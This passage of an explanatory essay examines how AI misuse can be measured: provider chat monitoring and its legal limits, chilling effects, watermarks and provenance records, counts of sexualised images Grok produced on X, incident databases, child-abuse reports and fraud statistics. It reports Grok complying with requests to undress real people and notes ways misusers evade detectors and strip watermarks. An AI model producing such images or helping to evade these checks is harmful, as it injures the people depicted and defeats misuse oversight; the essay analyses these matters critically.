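The 30-day rule helps Anthropic spot people who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. But it is a compromise, because the provider never has more than about a third of a three-month project at once unless something triggers a flag.

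Under the customer-held arrangement, Anthropic's software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. This suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. It is less useful if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer receives the warning.

Encrypted processing hides the most from the provider. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) describes a service that runs Google's large models in the cloud but aims to keep data as private as if it were processed on a phone. The hardware encrypts memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Google says the design lets only the user access their data. A provider could still run a safety check inside the hardware, but staff could not read a flagged conversation unless the system released it. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge known weaknesses in the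 current generation of such hardware, so the protection has limits.

### What the law allows and requires

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications, but with broad exceptions. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of the provider's own rights and property. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, although lawyers often question whether that is enough.

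The emergency exception matters most for referrals. A provider may give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury, but it has no clear duty to do so. In less urgent cases, the police normally need a court order or other legal process.

Child sexual abuse material is different because a provider that finds it must report it. The law does not require providers to look for it, which is partly why the law has survived in court. The Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches by the government, and usually does not cover searches that a company chooses to make. If Congress ordered providers to scan every chat, the scanning might count as a government search. But as de Mello Barreto points out, a company can avoid having to report by not looking.

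Governments can also ask for data themselves. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI lists 620 requests for information other than content, such as account details, and 146 for content, such as conversations.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a provider needs a legal basis for monitoring that uses personal data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. The provider must collect no more data than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, politics and sexuality, all of which people discuss with chatbots. The regulation does not forbid providers from warning the police, and its preamble treats reporting a possible crime as a legitimate interest.

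The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor, but a hosting service must tell the authorities if it comes to suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. American law lacks this reporting duty. It is less clear which chatbots count as hosting services under the Act.

Truly anonymous data falls outside the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives providers a reason to prefer tools like Clio. According to the appendix to Anthropic's pilot, the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines say that anonymous data must not single out a person, be matchable to other records about them, or support a specific conclusion about them. Results that meet all three conditions can be shared freely, but the provider must still follow the regulation while it processes the original chats.

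### Do people hold back?

Monitoring could do harm even if no reviewer ever read an innocent person's chat, because people might stop asking sensitive questions. Some of the clearest evidence comes from government surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Visits fell immediately, and the longer trend also changed. Reading these articles was legal, so many of the people who stayed away had presumably done nothing wrong.

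That finding may not carry over to chatbots, because Wikipedia readers can find the same facts elsewhere and news about a spy agency is more alarming than a company's privacy policy. People still bring serious matters to AI. In Anthropic's pilot, the Stanford team found that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money.

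Chat logs contain only the questions people decided to ask. If a woman wants to know how to leave a violent husband but closes the chat without asking because she fears being reported, she leaves no record. A would-be attacker who gives up for the same reason leaves none either, so the provider cannot tell this harm and this benefit apart.

To test properly whether monitoring discourages questions, researchers could tell a random group of users in detail how it works and compare their later questions with those of a control group. Even a small effect could matter at this scale. If one user in 1,000 held back a question about illness or abuse, that would be 1.2 million of the invented provider's 1.2 billion users, or 1,000 for every planner.

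### The case for closer checks on the gravest risks

One argument for closer monitoring is that the base-rate problem is much smaller when the provider watches fewer people and the harmful project takes many requests. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* makes this argument about biological weapons. It proposes keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of the general model and offering it through a separate service, which users could join only after proving their identity, for example with a passport. Experts would read the most suspicious requests, and the provider would ban anyone caught misusing the service and report them to the authorities.

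A weak detector might then be enough. Suppose a project needs 100 harmful requests, and the detector has a 5% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching the user at least once is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

Identity checks matter because a banned user could otherwise open another account and continue the misuse. The assumption that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught is doubtful, since someone who finds a wording that fools the detector once can probably use it again. Redwood Research hopes to make this harder by combining several different detectors.

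Honest users would lose some privacy too. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a scientist who sends 100 of them has about a 10% chance that an expert will read at least one. But the total would be modest. If 50,000 scientists each sent 100 requests, experts would read about 5,000 harmless requests, compared with the 1.2 million people flagged every week in the violence example.

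Another argument for wider monitoring is that a banned user can move to a different provider. De Mello Barreto therefore sees a need for central reporting, so that a company that discovers misuse can warn the others, and suggests that legislators consider requiring records like those banks keep. These could cover specific signs of catastrophic misuse and leave out ordinary conversations.

### The case for strong protection

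An AI chat may show what someone fears, whom they love and what they are ashamed of, which is more personal than the purchases in their bank records. De Mello Barreto compares AI chats with phone location records, which the US Supreme Court protected in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Courts applying that decision consider how revealing the data is, how much it covers and whether people can avoid its collection. Chats are revealing, and many people use them. People can still avoid them, but this will get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary office software.

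Defenders of privacy also worry about false reports. The news site Futurism asked how OpenAI would protect people from impostors who type violent threats in someone else's name to get armed police sent to that person's home. Better detection of threats would not solve this, since a good detector should flag the threat no matter who typed it. The police or the provider would have to establish who did.

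A monitoring system built to find bomb-makers could also be used later to search for drug users or protesters, and a government could demand its records. De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards including automatic deletion, a ban on handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, independent oversight boards and a right to sue. These would help, but a later government could repeal them and keep the monitoring system, so it is safer if the provider never stores the data.

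Determined wrongdoers can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model, whereas most ordinary users will stay on monitored platforms. This is a strong argument against universal identity checks, which would burden everyone, but a weaker one against checks on a specialised biology service, as long as open-weight models cannot give the same help. Redwood Research accepts that its proposals do nothing about open models. On this evidence, narrow checks for the gravest risks are much easier to justify than closer reading of everybody's chats.

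### What full monitoring would leave unseen

If a provider ignored these objections, identified every user, kept every conversation and hired enough people to read them all, it would find more coordinated spam and more second accounts. It would also see what a banned user had asked over several years, and would probably refer more people to the police.

Even with usage monitoring, a provider would know only what people told the model, not what they intended or did elsewhere. Its records might also differ from the text people ended up using, since the Stanford team found that people usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it verbatim.

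Even complete records would not show how much harm the monitoring had prevented. Once the police have visited the 1,016 planners whom the hypothetical provider reports each week, nobody can tell from the chat logs which of them would otherwise have attacked.

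## What can be learned outside the platform

Other people and organizations sometimes have information that a provider's records lack. Social media companies hold the posts, the police take crime reports, and victims know what they lost. This information becomes evidence about AI misuse only when someone connects it to a model. The most direct way to make that connection possible is to mark the model's output, so that anyone who finds it later can tell where it came from.

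### Watermarks and signed records

One well-known method of watermarking text, or hiding a statistical pattern in it, works roughly like this:

1. Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division changes from word to word.
2. The software makes the green words slightly more likely.
3. Anyone who has the key can later repeat the divisions and count the green words.

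About half the words in ordinary writing should be green. If a 200-word message contains 130 green words, it almost certainly carries the watermark, because unmarked text would contain that many less than once in 10,000 messages. Watermark detectors report this kind of probability as a p-value, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. A short text message is much harder to judge. If 13 of its 20 words are green, the proportion is the same, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. Rewriting also weakens the evidence. If it leaves only 108 of 200 words green, chance alone would produce at least that many about 14% of the time.

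Code is harder to watermark than prose because the method needs points where the model could reasonably choose among several words, and a program often allows only one correct next symbol. Images, audio and video contain far more detail that software can adjust without anyone noticing, so Susser and colleagues consider them relatively easy to watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, in which an encoder adds the mark to a finished picture and a matching decoder checks for it.

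A signed provenance record is a statement of how a file was made, which software signs cryptographically and attaches to the file. AI companies, news organisations and social media platforms support the main standard, C2PA. Checking a record involves no statistics, because the signature no longer matches if someone has altered the statement. But the record is stored in the file's metadata, which anyone can remove, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that social media platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads.

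| Content | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Often survives cropping, compression and other common edits | Lost when a platform strips the metadata |
| Video | Room for a strong mark, as in images | Lost in the same way |
| Text | Weak in short passages, and rewriting can erase it | Usually left behind when somebody copies the text |
| Code | Usually weaker than in prose | Usually left behind when somebody copies the code |

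Marks that identify AI-generated content can disappear by accident or because somebody removes them. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the system. Some content was never marked in the first place. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI chose not to watermark ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because people might use the product less.

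Platforms also miss marked content that nobody has tried to disguise. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. In an earlier audit, Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts, about a third. These audits test the whole process from generation to labelling, so a missing label doesn't prove the watermark was gone. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

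The public detectors can also fail. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) describes Gemini failing to find the watermark in a marked video because the user had shown it an unmarked image earlier in the chat. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors at 13 AI companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one of the detectors.

Legal pressure may improve this. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, all AI providers that offer products in the EU had to make their content detectable by 2 December 2026, and California has a similar law for providers with at least a million users. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's accompanying voluntary code of practice recommends both signed metadata and watermarks, and treats logging (keeping a record of the provider's outputs) as a supplement better suited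 to text.

### What a mark can measure

A watermark in a scam email would show which company's model wrote it, even if the company had kept no copy. It would not show who sent the email, whether the recipient believed it, or whether the scammer could have done just as well without the model. Watermarks also don't distinguish harmful content from harmless content, such as a propaganda image from a birthday card. And someone has to run a detector to find the watermark, which is unlikely for a private WhatsApp message.

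Susser and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and propose a different use. They compare watermarks to the traces of disease that epidemiologists measure in wastewater, which show how widespread an infection is without identifying the patients. A platform could test a large sample of posts and estimate how many came from a given model. Because the detector makes errors, the estimate needs a correction:

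share marked = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 9% of all posts and would mistakenly flag 5% of unmarked ones. If it catches half of the marked posts, then about 8.9% of all posts are marked, compared with about 4.7% if it catches 90% of them. The detection rate depends on how much people edit the text before posting it, so the platform would have to estimate that as well.

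This would let providers measure how much of their output reaches a particular place, which they cannot do now. For example, a sudden rise in marked reviews on a shopping site might expose a spam campaign. But honest people also post AI-written text, so the share of posts that are marked doesn't show how many are harmful.

### The Grok images

In early 2026, outsiders could count one kind of abusive output without tracing it, because both the request and the result were public. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Users could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account would post the result in the same thread.

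On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women in photographs surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, the *New York Times*, used one AI model to identify images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand.

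The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, instead took a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The non-profit AI Forensics had already examined a slightly earlier sample for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and it repeated the exercise in mid-January for *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The only large count from after the restrictions is in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) at Delft University of Technology.

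| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
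| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | 2.94% to 3.05% |

Different definitions explain far more of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million than sampling error, which explains almost none of it. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in swimwear or underwear, while the *Times* aimed for a conservative figure. With 20,000 random images, the 95% margin on the larger estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. Neither method could establish consent. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in its sample, which gives a margin of roughly 4,500 either way, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

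A separate 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh supports the general scale of the *Times* estimate, which implies a daily average of 200,000 images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or around 160,000 a day.

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January and announced on 14 January that it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The fall from 53% to below 10% in AI Forensics' two samples is good evidence that the restrictions changed what appeared on X, because the same group used a similar measure both times. The Delft figure isn't comparable with those two. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations, found 50,041 with Grok images they could still retrieve, and had an AI model flag 2,643.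 One person reviewed these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The lower figure of 2.94% excludes 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

They could not retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for being abusive. Even if all of those images had been abusive, the share would still have been under 6%. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so banning them could have prevented a good deal of the abuse, if they had not returned or found another tool.

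A published image can harm the person in it even if nobody acts on it, so counting outputs here comes closer to measuring harm than counting phishing emails does. The count still omits how many people saw each image and how it affected the victim's life. However, outsiders could check whether X had removed an image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

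How much abuse the restrictions prevented overall is much harder to estimate. They did not at first cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that Grok could produce far more explicit images than on X. Euronews (2026) reports that the group examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some users may have moved from the public account to the private app, where only xAI could count them. Researchers can study even public data only if the platform's owner tolerates them. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch writes that X blocked the organisation's work on the problem.

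### Incident databases

Few kinds of misuse happen so publicly, so researchers often use databases of AI incidents. The cases in the AI Incident Database come mainly from news reports that volunteers submit. The OECD runs a similar monitor, and AI writes many of its entries.

Entries differ in how much harm they cover. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers around 3 million images in a single incident. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is a second entry on the same story. Counting entries gives these two the same weight as two scams with one victim each. The first entry, from January, also describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the estimate behind it did not establish.

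Most kinds of AI incident have no complete record to check a database against, but self-driving cars are an exception. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (ICML 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these reports to test the AI Incident Database.

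The monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell in step. News often appears late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The highest correlation they found was 0.199, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", once using the news reports and once using the official ones. The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, so the study used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

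κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would have produced 9.7% agreement, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Part of this poor result was unavoidable. The news database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and those months could not match because the official record had incidents in every month. In the other 39, the two sources matched 13 times, which is still weak when chance alone would have produced about eight matches. (The number of months is doubtful, since the study's dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.) The sources also differed in scope, because the database included some incidents outside California and journalists tend to ignore minor bumps. But anyone who uses a news database to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous faces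 the same problems.

The mileage reports were as important as the collision data, because incident counts alone would have shown no improvement. The number of incidents reported in the news stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the cars drove many more miles, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the trend was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the news reports than software can. They read the individual stories and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's deployment in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. They say these events identify two of the most important shifts in the official data. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the industry's history, so a fairer test would use experts who had not seen the official record.

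The study also examined 296 deepfake incidents. News reports surged in 2023, but after adjusting for publicity and for the popularity of deepfake software, the researchers dated the lasting increase to March 2022. This estimate was stable when they changed the model's settings, but it could still be wrong. The same sort of analysis failed when checked against the collision reports, and nobody can run that check for deepfakes because no official count exists.

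*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model software with a ranking based on incidents. Agreement was weak (kappa 0.20, 90% interval −0.16 to 0.57) and could be no better than chance. Neither ranking was known to be right, so the weak agreement does not show which one to trust.

### Reports of child abuse material

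Reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house, seem more reliable because the law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the same months of 2025.

The report totals measure detections rather than the number of children involved. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports with more information. A single child can also appear in many reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions one child whose images have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. OpenAI's increase could therefore reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or more duplicates.

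Amazon's reports show how misleading such a number can be. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports that companies had marked "Generative AI", 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* wrote of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, explains that Amazon had been scanning pictures from the public web before using them to train AI models, and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. They were marked "Generative AI" because the reporting form had one checkbox for anything to do with generative AI.

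By the end of the year Amazon had filed 1,098,047 such reports. When people at Amazon later reviewed the material, they found that 99.6% of the reports were false positives. Amazon withdrew all but the 4,376 correct ones.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the remaining AI-related reports from 2025. More than 30,000 described users who uploaded a file and typed a request to try to generate abuse material, and more than 7,000 described users who had generated or possessed it. Another 133,000 were too vague to show how anyone had used AI. A report of a blocked attempt does not show whether the user made the image elsewhere or was also abusing a child.

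A better measure of protection would start with the children who have been identified. NCMEC says that investigators have identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material since 2023, but it does not say how many of these identifications began with an AI company's report. To find a child, the police usually need to know at least where the offence took place. In 2025 more than half of the reports from 12 companies, including xAI and Character Technologies, lacked that information, although NCMEC says xAI's reports have since improved. OpenAI has proposed including users' prompts in reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. This would help investigators understand a case. To use the reports as evidence of protection, NCMEC would also need the police to tell it how many led them to a child in danger.

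### What fraud victims can tell

Fraud statistics cover losses, which an AI provider cannot see. Police and consumer agencies record how much victims lost, how they paid and what kind of story the scammer told. These records omit victims who were too embarrassed to complain. Surveys of random households can reach some of those people, and so give a better idea of the total.

Neither source is good at establishing the role of AI. A victim may notice a cloned voice or a strange video, but a well-written message could come from a model or a person. Suppose 30% of scams involved AI, and a survey asked victims whether they thought the scammer used it. If 40% of the victims of scams that used AI said yes, and 20% of the others wrongly said yes, then 26% of all respondents would say yes, and more than half of those would be mistaken. If the true share doubled to 60%, the share saying yes would rise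 only to 32%.

Publicity could affect the reported share more than the scammers do. If news stories about deepfakes raised the rate of mistaken suspicion from 20% to 30%, the reported share would rise from 26% to 33% even if the use of AI did not change. The correction for watermark detectors would work here too, but it requires knowing how often victims guess correctly. The police could find out by comparing victims' answers with evidence on the computers they seize from scammers.

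Even perfect answers would give only the losses from scams that involved AI. If those scams took $100 million and the same scammers would have taken $80 million without AI, then AI added $20 million. A safeguard at one company could have prevented at most that company's share of the $20 million. Fraud figures are therefore most useful for estimating how much a typical victim of each kind of scam loses. A real average could replace the invented $2,000 in the earlier scam example.

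### Sharing cases between providers

When a banned user moves to a competitor, each company sees only what the user did on its own platform. If providers compared records, they could estimate what share of banned users reappear elsewhere, which is the displacement rate missing from the formula for harm prevented.

Child protection already has a working system for sharing information between companies. NCMEC's analysts check an abuse image at least three times before adding its digital fingerprint to a list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, which use the list voluntarily. Exact copies of an image have the same fingerprint on every platform, but matching people would be much less reliable because a scammer can quickly change an email address. An estimate of displacement based on shared account details would therefore be a minimum, and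 it would also miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

Sharing could also help providers estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one provider finds 60 scam networks, another finds 50, and ten are on both lists. If all the networks used both companies' models and the two searches were independent, there would be about 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300 networks, of which the providers had found 100. But careless networks are easier for both companies to catch, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

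A shared blacklist can spread mistakes. Each of the bans that Anthropic later reversed on appeal might have locked a user out of several services at once. Providers could avoid much of this by sharing scrambled identifiers only for counting, and by requiring each company to investigate before it bans anyone.

### Reporting side effects, as in medicine

Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. A usable report normally identifies a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and a harmful event. A similar scheme for AI could work when people know which product was involved, such as when a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves. The victim of a scam email usually can't name the product that wrote it. A watermark still detectable in the email would identify the product, which may be the most useful way watermarks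 can help measure harm.

Drug regulators do not treat the number of reports as the number of injuries, because most side effects go unreported. Instead they look for products with an unusual pattern:

reporting ratio = share of one product's reports that mention an event ÷ share of all other products' reports that mention it

If 40 of 1,000 reports about one voice generator mention fraud (4%), compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about its competitors (1%), fraud is mentioned four times as often in reports about that product. That would be a reason to investigate the product, although the difference could also be due to a recent newspaper article about it. Such a reporting scheme would give early warning of new kinds of harm and describe how serious they are, but it would not measure how often they occur.

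### What the law now requires

Estimating how often incidents occur requires a duty to report them and a measure of use, such as the miles driven by self-driving companies' cars. For AI providers, that measure could be the number of conversations they handle, which they already know. However, existing laws on AI incidents mostly cover events much rarer than scams.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A major attack that used a model might qualify, but thousands of small frauds probably would not.

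California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term mainly covers developers losing control of a model and catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

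These duties could supply a fairly complete count of known disasters, whereas counts from news databases may be incomplete. They would add little information about everyday misuse, and a company can report only what it discovers. The self-driving rule works because a company will almost always notice when its car hits something, but an AI provider may never learn that its model helped with a theft.

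For common misuse, a more useful rule would require banks, police forces and messaging companies to report cases in a standard form, including any watermark or account details that pointed to a model. Regulators could combine those reports with providers' usage figures to calculate a rate of reported misuse. If cases were counted regularly enough, researchers could also see whether the count changed when a provider introduced or withdrew a safeguard. Researchers have used weekly attack counts in a similar way to study attack-for-hire websites.
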